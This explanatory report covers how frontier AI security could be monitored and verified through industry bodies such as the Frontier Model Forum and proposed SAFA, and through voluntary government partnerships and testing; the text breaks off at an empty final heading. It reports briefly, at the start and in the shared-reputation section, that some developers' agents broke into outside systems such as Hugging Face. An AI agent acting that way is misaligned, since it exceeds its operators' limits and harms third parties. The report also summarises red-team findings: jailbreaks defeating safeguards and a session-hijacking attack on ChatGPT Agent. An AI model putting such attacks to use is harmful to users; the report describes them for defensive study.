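# Monitoring and verifying AI security through voluntary bodies and public-private partnerships

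## What has to be checked, and who could check it

AI security is the protection of AI systems from theft, sabotage and misuse. It covers the code and data used to build a system, the computers that run it and, most importantly, the model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. AI security also includes the newer task of keeping AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with their own tools and network access, within the limits their operators set. In 2026, some developers' agents broke into outside systems.

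The term "AI security" used to have a narrower meaning. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Security Priorities* that early work dealt mostly with doctored inputs that fool a classifier and with poisoned training data. The field widened after GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and language models began to turn from components into general platforms.

Frontier developers, the companies that build models at or near the highest current level of capability, hold the assets and nearly all the information about how well they guard them. Customers, governments and the public mostly have to rely on the developer's word. Two kinds of arrangement might give them more to rely on without a new law. Companies can form or join a voluntary body, which they can leave without legal consequence. They can also enter a public-private partnership, an ongoing arrangement in which government and companies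 share information, money, staff or tasks.

Weights get most of the attention because training a model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (fragments of words) from a finished model. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The developer's usage monitoring also doesn't cover the stolen copy. By 2024, RAND knew of at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked permanently.

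### Monitoring and verification

Suppose a developer claims that no single employee can copy its model weights. Monitoring the developer means continuously collecting its access logs, receiving alerts when an unusual amount of data moves, and learning of incidents as they happen. Verifying the claim means gathering evidence on whether it is true. A verifier would get the list of accounts that can read the storage, check that the software requires a second person's approval for each request (multiparty authorization), and look for stray copies elsewhere on the network. She would then ask someone with an ordinary researcher's permissions to try to take the weights out.

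A year of logs with no incidents would look the same whether the developer's claim is true or its staff could have copied the weights at any time but didn't. Verification can show that the claim is true when it is checked, but the finding can become outdated. A finding that was correct in March can be wrong in April if an administrator gives a contractor a way around the approval step.

For AI, it is safer to treat monitoring and verification as separate tasks, because a body can easily do one without the other. For example, an association that circulates incident reports among its members observes a good deal but verifies very little. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) instead counts automated monitoring as one kind of verification, along with audits, reporting duties with spot checks, and signed self-assessments. That suits a system like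 payment cards, where network scans help to decide whether a firm complies.

Standards for AI security have multiplied, but Gekker and colleagues write that organisations and regulators still lack practical ways to establish who complies with them, and that no reliable testing tools exist for many attacks specific to AI. Three of these authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments and audits to AI developers, and the paper's disclosure states that its recommendations could enlarge that market. A RAND report had already called the assessment of real systems "a challenging and even controversial task" in 2024, but it is not quite independent support because one of its co-authors came from the same company, then called Pattern Labs.

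### What a checker would examine

The obvious first thing to check is where the weights are stored. RAND recommends that even a modestly secure developer keep them only on servers, never on local devices, and track every copy on its network. But the speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, says that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own laptops. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, which makes them slower to steal. If hardware capped outgoing data at one megabyte a second, copying out two terabytes would take more than three weeks. A checker can test whether such a cap exists, but the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about its value. Some thought rate limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

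The next thing to check is staff access, starting with how many people can reach the weights. Some of the same experts held that no developer can secure its weights unless it cuts that number to the low tens, while others found such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND gets around this disagreement by suggesting an interface that lets researchers use a model but not copy it. A checker would want to see that interface, the rules for approving access, and the programme for detecting malicious insiders.

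Developers also move weights between environments, so an outsider who tests only the public service checks only one of the places that need protection. RAND distinguishes five: training, research, deployment inside the company, the public service that customers reach over the internet, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises.

Test environments for agents have to be checked separately, because RAND's 2024 work covers only theft of the weights, not sabotage or misuse. A developer could satisfy every measure in that work and still run tests from which an agent can reach the open internet. For agents, a checker would ask questions closer to the agenda of Gekker and colleagues: which systems an agent has permission to access, who can audit those permissions, and whether the agent could attack the computers that host it.

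From its third security level upwards, RAND expects the whole supply chain, including air conditioners, to match the developer's own standard. A checker may therefore also need evidence from chip makers, cloud companies and software vendors that never joined the arrangement and have no obligation to it.

Finally, incident records show how security worked in practice, including what went wrong, when the developer noticed, and what it changed afterwards. But a developer can record only what it has noticed, and according to RAND, most advanced intruders stay inside a system for years before anyone finds them.

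This kind of inspection hardly works for another asset, the techniques and design know-how behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines this knowledge, which is held in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. An inspector cannot count copies of an idea as she can copies of a file. The experts in that study worried most about human sources, including employees who let something slip in casual talk or a conference presentation.

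A checker with narrow access can find faults but can't vouch for the security of the whole system. RAND lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories and warns that spending on defenses against one category does not make up for a gap in another. Even a perfect approval system for the main store of model weights does little to prevent theft if a forgotten copy sits on a test server.

### The five security levels

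How much protection is enough depends on the attacker. In 2024, RAND proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attacker that a system should be able to stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the attacker definitions, including rough limits on each attacker's people, time and money.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's means, at most | Some measures that first appear |
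|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals who seize an easy opportunity | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, the company's own insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; an insider has less money but real access | Multiparty authorization, interfaces that hinder copying |
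| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, state support | Hardware limits on output, encryption of weights even while in use |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, state support | Complete network isolation of stored weights, supervised access for everyone |

The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 must also meet the requirements of SL1 to SL3. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four, and SL5 requires eight. The levels cover insider threats only from SL3 up, so a developer that promises protection from a lone employee is making an SL3 claim, which an SL2 assessment would not test.

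RAND words its claims more cautiously at the higher security levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" thwart most of its attackers. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be achieved and would probably require help from the national security community. Work on SL5 has since started, and the first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets requirements for AI data centres using RAND's terms, appeared in 2026.

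A checker can rely quite firmly on the lower levels of the scale, where the 32 people RAND interviewed largely agreed on the measures. They disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND offers the lists as benchmarks for security teams and says they are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. Two competent auditors could therefore disagree about whether a developer had reached SL4. Gekker and colleagues list clear criteria for the higher levels as work still to be done.

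### What a working regime needs

Someone has to enforce a scale and a checklist. Mitch and colleagues, also at RAND, compared American security regimes in industries ranging from nuclear power to health care and payment cards, and found four elements in all of them. The claim about the lone employee illustrates what each element does.

- **Leadership and capacity.** Somebody needs the authority to ask for the access list, the engineers to understand it and the budget to come back next year.
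- **Security requirements.** A rule has to state what counts as adequate. A prescriptive rule would demand that two named people approve every export of the weights. An outcome-based rule would demand only that no one person can remove them, and leave the method to the developer.
- **Compliance verification.** Somebody has to find out whether the rule holds in practice, by audit, spot check, automated scan or, at the weakest, a signed statement from the developer.
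- **Enforcement.** A failure must cost something. The regime can impose a fine, withdraw a licence or contract, or publish the failure.

Mitch and colleagues found less compliance and more security gaps where one element was weak. The American health department, which enforces the rules on patient records, lost 30 per cent of its investigative staff between 2010 and 2023 while complaints and breaches multiplied. The Defense Department had clear requirements and could withhold valuable contracts, but it let contractors assess their own compliance. When auditors examined a sample of contractors in 2019, they found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor login.

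These findings concern compliance, which does not guarantee security. Mitch and colleagues had too little public data on the firms' security records to tell which approach protects best. The four elements are best read as conditions without which a regime tends to fail, but a regime that has all four may still enforce the wrong rules.

### Why a firm may spend too little

Monitoring and verification are needed because developers may not invest in the right amount of security on their own, even when they are well informed and act in good faith.

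Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $50 million and reduces expected losses by $30 million for the developer and $100 million for outsiders. The safeguard has a net benefit of $80 million overall, but the developer would lose $20 million by adopting it, so it leaves the safeguard out. Economists call the $100 million benefit to outsiders an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who have no part in the decision. Mitch and colleagues see this mismatch between private and public benefit as a reason for the security rules for chemical plants and nuclear reactors. Competition makes the mismatch worse, because a developer that buys the safeguard when its rivals don't has $50 million less to spend on competing with them.

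To change the decision, someone has to shift the developer's balance by more than 20. A subsidy, a certificate that wins customers, or a fine could do this. If a checker would notice the missing safeguard only one time in four, the fine must exceed 80 for the expected penalty to exceed 20. Weaker verification therefore requires harsher penalties, which a voluntary body has little power to impose because its members can leave.

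It also matters who the outsiders are. If rival developers bear much of the 100, because a theft at one company would damage them all, they have a reason to band together and insist on the safeguard. Industry-led regimes arose in roughly this way in electricity and payment cards, where one careless member endangers the rest. If the general public bears the 100 instead, the members of an industry group gain little by insisting on the safeguard.

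The private benefit may be higher than 30, because weights are a developer's most valuable property and a company with a reputation to lose has its own motive to guard them. If the benefit were 60, the developer would buy the safeguard unprompted. A benefit that high is quite plausible for the cheap, standard measures of SL1 and SL2. It is less plausible at SL4 and SL5, where the measures slow down daily research and the attacker is a foreign state whose gains could hurt many people besides the developer.

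### Five candidates

Gekker and colleagues name regulators, hired auditors, certification bodies and the developers themselves as possible users of assessment methods. If developers assess themselves, outsiders still have only the developers' word. Government agencies that work with developers by agreement could also do the checking, as could open communities of researchers and volunteers. Mitch and colleagues, who compare four models of governance, expect legal mandates to provide the most security but also to place the heaviest burden on industry.

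The table below describes each arrangement in its pure form and gives its usual source of funding. Real arrangements mix these forms. In the American electricity industry, for example, an industry group writes the standards and a federal regulator approves and enforces them.

| Arrangement | Who joins | Who pays | What the checker sees | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body | Developers that choose to | Members, through fees | What members agree to share or open to assessors | A plan of correction, publicity, loss of certificate or membership |
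| Government partner | Developers that choose to, with one or more agencies | Taxpayers; developers lend staff and systems | What the agreement opens, which the agency can compare with secret intelligence | Advice and repairs; at worst an end to cooperation |
| Independent auditor | Developers that hire one, by choice or because customers or the law insist | Usually the developer under audit | Systems, records and staff within the scope of the contract | An adverse report, whose force depends on who reads it |
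| Open community | Any researcher or volunteer | Donors, volunteers' own time, developers' rewards for reported flaws | Public products, published documents, open code | Publicity, and a repair if the developer agrees |
| Legal regulator | Every developer that the law covers | Taxpayers, or fees on the industry | Whatever the law lets inspectors demand | Orders to correct, fines, suspension of operations |

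## The case for industry bodies that police their own members

Supporters of self-policing start from the fact that the people who know best how a frontier developer could lose its weights already work for frontier developers. An engineer who has built an approval system for one company's weights knows which shortcuts busy colleagues take around it, and she will notice when another company's documents describe a system that nobody uses. A government inspector could take years to learn as much. Mitch and colleagues doubt that an industry body would get developers to comply, but they accept that companies that write their own rules may find the measures that provide the most security for the money, and may follow them with more conviction than they would a government checklist.

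Supporters also expect managers to be more candid with their peers than with a regulator. A manager who admits a mistake to a regulator risks a fine, and the admission may come out in court or in the press. If she tells a peer at another company in confidence, she gets advice, and the peer can check their own company for the same fault.

Members also have a selfish reason to be strict with one another. In the earlier example, buying the $50 million safeguard left a developer $20 million worse off. If each purchase saves rival developers more than that in expected losses, the industry as a whole gains by making every member buy the safeguard, even if no member cares about the public.

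Many industries have codes of conduct, such as Responsible Care in chemicals. Supporters of self-policing most often cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which goes further by sending inspectors. American nuclear utilities set it up to examine one another's plants.

### How INPO works

US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, after President Carter's commission on the Three Mile Island accident told the industry to set and police its own standards. On 28 March that year, a reactor at the Pennsylvania plant had partly melted down after a relief valve stuck open and the operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had made the same mistake without serious harm, but nobody had passed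 the lesson on to Three Mile Island.

According to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), they did so because they recognised that the conduct of any one utility affects them all. The title of the political scientist Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), expresses the same idea. The NRC report counts 27 members and describes an unusual arrangement in which the utilities oversee INPO but also give it ample authority to press any of them to change. Executives of the member utilities fill INPO's board, and an NRC description of INPO lists 12 chief executives and two presidents.

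INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes INPO staff as well as engineers and managers on loan from other utilities. For about two weeks they watch control-room shifts, follow maintenance crews and interview employees, comparing what they find with performance objectives that the utilities helped write. They report strengths and weaknesses to the plant's managers and the utility's chief executive. The utility responds with a plan to address the weaknesses, and the next team checks whether the utility carried it out.

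Each plant also gets a score, with 1 as the best. INPO keeps the scores from the public but shares them with the utilities' chief executives, who care about their peers' opinion. Rees describes closed sessions at the chief executives' annual conference in which INPO's president went through the plants' ratings. The head of a badly rated utility had to sit there while his peers learned that his plant was putting theirs at risk.

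A bad score can also cost a utility money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company that the utilities own, considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. According to *our Partners*, a web page on organisations in the nuclear industry, NEIL covers property damage, decontamination, decommissioning and the cost of interrupted supply. Federal law links the utilities' finances even more directly. If an accident does more damage to the public than the plant's own liability insurance covers, the operators of all the other reactors must contribute, up to well over $100 million per reactor.

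The NRC reinforces pressure from peers because it licenses every commercial reactor and can shut any of them down. Rees thought INPO owed much of its influence to this backing. INPO cannot fine a utility or close a plant, but its officials could remind a stubborn manager that the NRC would deal with him if they could not. The arrangement also needed legal protection for the secrecy of INPO's reports. When a campaign group sued for copies in the NRC's files, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that an agency may withhold information that a company supplied voluntarily and would not normally release.

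INPO's job is narrower than the comparison with AI security suggests. Its mission is excellence in safety and reliability, according to INPO executive Jeff Place in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). Mitch and colleagues class the rules that protect American reactors against attackers as a government regime. So the nuclear industry has peers check for careless operation but does not leave protection against saboteurs to them.

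### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much pressure INPO can put on a plant's owner. INPO's inspectors had criticised the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, had changed little. In March 1987 the NRC learned that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. The company drew up a recovery plan that dealt mainly with the operators. INPO's president, Zack Pate, judged the plan inadequate, and early in 1988 he took his criticism of senior management to the company's board of directors. The company's president resigned, its chairman retired early, and the plant restarted in 1989 under new leadership.

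INPO secured a change in the company's leadership, which a regulator rarely asks for. Its diagnosis was also better than the company's own, which fits the claim that insiders know where to look. But years of confidential criticism had not been enough. The directors acted only once the NRC had closed the plant and it was losing money every day.

In March 2002, workers repairing the reactor vessel lid at Davis-Besse, the plant where the warning had gone unheeded before Three Mile Island, found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity through the thick steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about a centimetre thick still held back the pressurised cooling water. The corrosion had been growing for years, and INPO had inspected the plant on its usual cycle throughout without finding the cavity. The NRC also missed it, and a few months earlier had agreed to let the owner, FirstEnergy, postpone an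 inspection of the lid.

INPO responded by sending every plant a report on the corrosion and the management failures behind it, and it later published principles for a strong safety culture. INPO was created to spread such lessons, and in this case it did. But it keeps its evaluations confidential, which makes managers candid but also means outsiders cannot readily find out whether its inspectors had seen signs of trouble and graded them too leniently.

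American reactors have run far more reliably since the 1980s, but nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to INPO. The NRC also tightened its oversight after Three Mile Island, and utilities had strong reasons to avoid long shutdowns. Place himself gives the utilities' own teams most of the credit and describes INPO as one of several contributors, along with NEIL and the industry's research institute.

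### The Frontier Model Forum

The existing AI body most like INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. Its director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee in June that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations in AI security (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Members fund the Forum through fees and their representatives sit on its board, according to its *Our mission*, which also rules out lobbying.

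In March 2025 all the member companies signed an agreement to share information, as the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* records. The agreement covers three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws in a model or its safeguards, such as poisoned training data or a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.
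- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including who might try and by what route.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in weapons development, cyberattack or autonomous action.

A year later, members had exchanged all three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026. They had shared collections of jailbreaks and ways to strengthen safeguards, and the Forum had used the material to write guidance on requests that could serve both legitimate and harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. It also planned to try sharing information with developers outside its membership. The Forum gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how many reports members exchanged or whether any member fixed a vulnerability as a result.

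In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began to pool methods for detecting Chinese attempts at adversarial distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one against its owner's terms. This account comes from *Frontier Model Forum*, an online commentary that relays a Bloomberg report, so the details deserve some caution. Distillation is a sensible subject for cooperation because it takes value from all three companies and they can discuss it without admitting any failings of their own.

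The same holds for much of what the agreement covers. A developer could report a new jailbreak, a hostile hacking group and a worrying test result without ever telling its rivals that one of its employees had taken a copy of the weights. An INPO team actively looks for embarrassing failures of this kind.

The Forum has also begun to write common grading scales. Late in 2026 it published a draft for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, open for comment until 21 December. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that assessors give a jailbreak zero to three points on each of four questions: how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The points combine into a rating from low to critical, and the first question carries the most weight. If developers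 adopt the scale, they could compare jailbreaks of one another's models, but it would not help anyone check how a developer stores its model weights.

The Forum describes its work as sharing information, developing good practice and funding research, none of which involves inspecting members' offices. The full agreement isn't public, as an online commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders don't know whether or how the Forum enforces it, or whether it could expel a company that withheld information. Its dealings with government are looser still. In the Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026), voluntary briefings to agencies may be informal, and both sides agree on what is useful to share. By the definitions used so far, the Forum does some monitoring but no verification.

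### RAND's design for a certification body

Mitch and colleagues sketch what a body with more power would look like. They call it the Frontier AI Security Standards Organization. A developer would be free to stay out, but one that joined would have to accept the body's rules and findings. Four committees would run it: one to write standards, one to decide on certificates, one to settle disputes and one to accredit auditors. Developers and technical experts would sit on them, with government liaisons who have no vote. The claim that no single employee can copy the weights would pass through the system like this:

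1. The standards committee writes the requirement, for instance that two people must approve every export of weights. It allows alternatives for developers whose systems work differently.
2. The developer registers its model and submits a self-assessment with technical details and security documents, which the body checks for completeness and for compliance with basic standards.
3. An accredited outside auditor tests whether the approval step works as the developer described it.
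4. The certification committee reads the audit and grants the certificate or demands corrections. A developer that disputes the findings can appeal to a neutral panel.
5. The body lists the model and its status in a public registry.
6. The developer reports security incidents and major changes promptly, and either can set off a new audit.
7. If the approval step later fails, the developer gets a deadline for repairing it, and auditors may return to check the repair. A developer that misses the deadline can lose its certificate, and the body publishes a summary of the violation.

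This sequence supplies most of what the Forum lacks, above all an outsider who tests the claim and a public record of the result. One detail that needs more work is whether certificates apply to developers or models, since the design refers to both in different places. A certificate for one model would provide little evidence about the security of an unregistered successor that the same company is training on a less protected cluster.

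Incentives are a bigger difficulty. In the $50 million example, the developer adopts the safeguard only if losing the certificate would cost it more than $20 million. Customers might make a certificate worth that much, but the design does not guarantee this. Publicity can increase the loss, since a developer named for a failure loses some of its reputation, but it also gives developers that expect to fail a reason not to join. Mitch and colleagues expect that the body would soften its requirements to attract members, and they rate both the security it would achieve and the likely compliance as medium-low. The AI industry also has no government-authorised powers to enforce its rules. Mitch and colleagues point out that the payment-card standard and NERC, the body that writes security rules for the American electricity grid, both rely on such powers.

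### What AI shares with nuclear power, and what it lacks

Three of the Forum's members are now trying to build something closer to RAND's design. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Most of the detail comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, 2026). Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and the companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would write rules on pre-release tests, incident reports and accrediting external auditors (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026), but nobody has yet explained how it would enforce them.

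A body of this kind would, from the start, share INPO's advantage of dealing with very few companies. Mitch and colleagues expect a small field to allow closer and more tailored oversight than is possible in regimes with thousands of members. The drawback is that some major companies may stay outside it. INPO includes every utility that runs a commercial reactor in the United States, whereas the Forum lacks SpaceX and Nvidia, both of which have signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. SAFA might cover even less of the industry at first. Li (2026), in a Chinese-language report for Wallstreetcn, writes that its planners do not expect to assess Meta or many developers of open models in the first round, and that some in the industry fear the body will shut such competitors out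 of standard-setting.

AI companies also share a reputation to some extent. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code, people worried about AI agents in general, not only OpenAI's. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, nevertheless rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Meta holds that each company should answer for its own products.

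Competition weakens the common interest further. When the utilities founded INPO, each sold power mostly in its own territory and won no customers when a neighbour's reactor closed. A frontier developer, by contrast, can gain customers when a rival suffers a breach. That gain offsets some of the damage to its own reputation, so the rivals' net loss may be less than the $20 million needed to make strictness worthwhile for the group.

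Rivalry also makes INPO's central method, peer inspection, hard to copy. A utility can let a competitor's engineers watch its control room for two weeks because they will see little they could use against it, but engineers from a rival AI developer would leave with design know-how. RAND's design avoids this problem by using independent auditors, but gives up some of the insider knowledge that made peer inspection attractive. Even exchanging documents carries legal risk for competitors. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily give an agency, a question answered for the nuclear industry in 1992.

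Frontier developers have no counterpart to NEIL, a jointly owned insurer that can charge higher premiums for poor ratings. American law also doesn't require developers to help pay for each other's accidents. If insurers or lawmakers created a financial link between developers, one company's failure would expose the others regardless of how much the public blamed the whole industry.

SAFA's lack of a regulator behind it may matter most. Its founders have modelled it on FINRA, the organisation that polices American brokerage firms, but brokers who deal with the public must join FINRA by law, and a federal agency supervises it. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, had asked in July for a standards body with American government backing, and the three companies at first wanted federal oversight too. According to Li, a draft executive order stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen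 Huang publicly opposed new controls, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. Without a regulator, a developer that disliked SAFA's verdict could leave and keep training models, whereas a utility that left INPO would still have to satisfy the NRC.

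## The case for voluntary partnership with government

A government can help check AI security without a new law by offering developers, or a body like SAFA, things that no company can buy and asking for access in return. An intelligence agency may know that a foreign service is trying to recruit a developer's engineers when the developer suspects nothing. Counterintelligence officers have legal powers to investigate the recruiters that a company's security department lacks. A state also employs hackers who can attack a developer's network, with its consent, using tools and methods that commercial testers don't have.

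Government hackers matter most for verification. An SL5 attacker may have 1,000 specialists, so if a developer claims to withstand one and hires a commercial team of ten to test the claim, the team's failure to break in is weak evidence. A government team's failure would be stronger evidence, although it too would cover only the routes the team tried in the time it had.

Gekker and colleagues add that only a government can run sites with classified protections or negotiate with other states about AI security. They say defence contracting is an imperfect model because in most earlier partnerships the government was the main developer of the technology and could write security into the project from the start. Private companies built frontier AI, so the government is joining late and has to ask them to cooperate.

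### How long the higher levels would take

Gekker and colleagues estimate that developers could use their own money to reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years. SL5 would take at least five years and need active support from national security agencies. These are expert judgements and could be quite wrong. If they are roughly right, a developer that started in early 2026 would reach SL5 in 2031 at the earliest, and in the meantime it would train several generations of models that a determined state might steal.

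A partnership that aims at SL5 therefore has to outlive elections and budget cycles. Gekker and colleagues cite a RAND study of American public-private partnerships in which contracts often ran for more than twenty years. They describe five forms that a partnership on AI security could take:

- **Infrastructure.** Government and developers build or share secure computing sites. The Energy Department's national laboratories are a natural place to start, because they already guard nuclear materials and secret weapons data.
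- **Knowledge-sharing.** Government specialists attack a developer's defences and explain how they got in, including by methods that a private tester would struggle to reproduce.
- **Research and development.** Public money supports slow work that companies tend to neglect, such as advanced cryptography.
- **Regulation.** The two sides write standards and try them out in pilots, for example by auditing access to weights or rehearsing a breach. This form stretches the word "voluntary", since the standards may later become mandatory.
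- **Finance.** The government pays part of the cost of expensive protection.

Only the attack exercises and the regulatory pilots would directly verify a developer's claims. A developer could train its models in a heavily guarded government data centre and still give one employee the power to copy them. But money and buildings give a government bargaining power, and Gekker and colleagues suggest tying government purchases to a verified security level. In the earlier example, a payment of $25 million would turn the developer's $20 million loss on the safeguard into a $5 million gain, and the government could withhold the payment until a tester confirmed that the safeguard worked.

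Government vetting could also reduce the danger from insiders. Commercial background checks mostly cover criminal records and past jobs, while security clearance investigators also look at a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel. Gekker and colleagues point to a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, and to North Koreans who used stolen identities to get remote technology jobs in America. They suggest either extending clearances to AI researchers in sensitive posts or borrowing parts of the process, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence.

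The experts who ranked priorities for this agenda thought partnerships were important but hard to arrange. They ranked partnerships sixth for importance but outside the top ten for cost-effectiveness, a measure that counts the effort of coordination as well as money. Background checks and information sharing did make that list. The ranking comes from a workshop of 14 people, with seven more judging difficulty, so small differences mean little. Irregular's disclosed commercial interest also extends to partnerships.

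### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. Suppose a developer is finishing a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The review would work like this:

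1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintain a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measure what a model can do in cyber operations.
2. The developer asks the government whether its model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials.
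3. If the model qualifies, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners. The order calls for safeguards on the developer's confidential information and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These might include a bank or an electricity company, which could use the model to find weaknesses in its own systems before attackers have anything as good.
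5. The developer decides when to release the model to everyone else. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or advance permission.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. Agencies may also get less than the 30-day maximum. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria cover too few models, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

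Officials were already choosing trusted partners before they finished the review's detailed framework, which is dated 31 July. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the government has listed 28 messages, the earliest from 25 June, telling AI developers which partners may have early access to a covered model. So part of the arrangement has operated in practice, although the list does not identify the models or show how anyone tested them.

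### Testing agreements in Washington and London

The Commerce Department has tested models by agreement for longer. Its testing centre, CAISSI, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and was called CAISI until autumn 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to give it access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements too in May 2026, bringing the total to five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

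*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what the model could do for someone who had bypassed the safeguards, or had stolen the weights and trained the safeguards away. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where specialists from several agencies can take part.

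Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, also relies on voluntary access. It cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. In late 2024, the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI and published their findings.

The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes tests of more than 30 models over two years. Institute staff found a way around the safeguards of every system they attacked, but the work was getting harder. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. The report doesn't name the two models, so it shows customers that safeguards are improving but not whose are better.

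Voluntary access has also led to security fixes. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to Build More Secure AI Systems* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the American centre found two unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent could take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day. This is the company's own account, and a developer has little reason to publicise a case that went badly. Still, the case shows that government testers can find security flaws that a well-funded developer has missed.

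### Gold Eagle

Executive Order 14409 also called for a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the administration launched in July as Gold Eagle. It looks for weaknesses in software that other organisations use, and does not examine AI developers. Advanced models can find these weaknesses far faster than most organisations can fix them, and several teams may scan the same program without knowing about each other.

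If a developer's model flags a possible flaw in a program that many hospitals run, the order calls for the clearinghouse to coordinate scanning among teams, confirm that the flaw is real, decide how urgent it is, and help get a patch to the hospitals. The Treasury leads the work with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

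*Intelligenza artificiale, test segreti di Trump in tribunale*, from the Italian site TecnoAndroid, reports that the government has not published the members or their terms, so it is hard to judge how well this works. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget. It also warned that attackers might target federal systems that hold large amounts of sensitive information about models and cyber threats. A list of confirmed, unpatched flaws would be especially valuable to attackers.

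### The Accord and its deadlines

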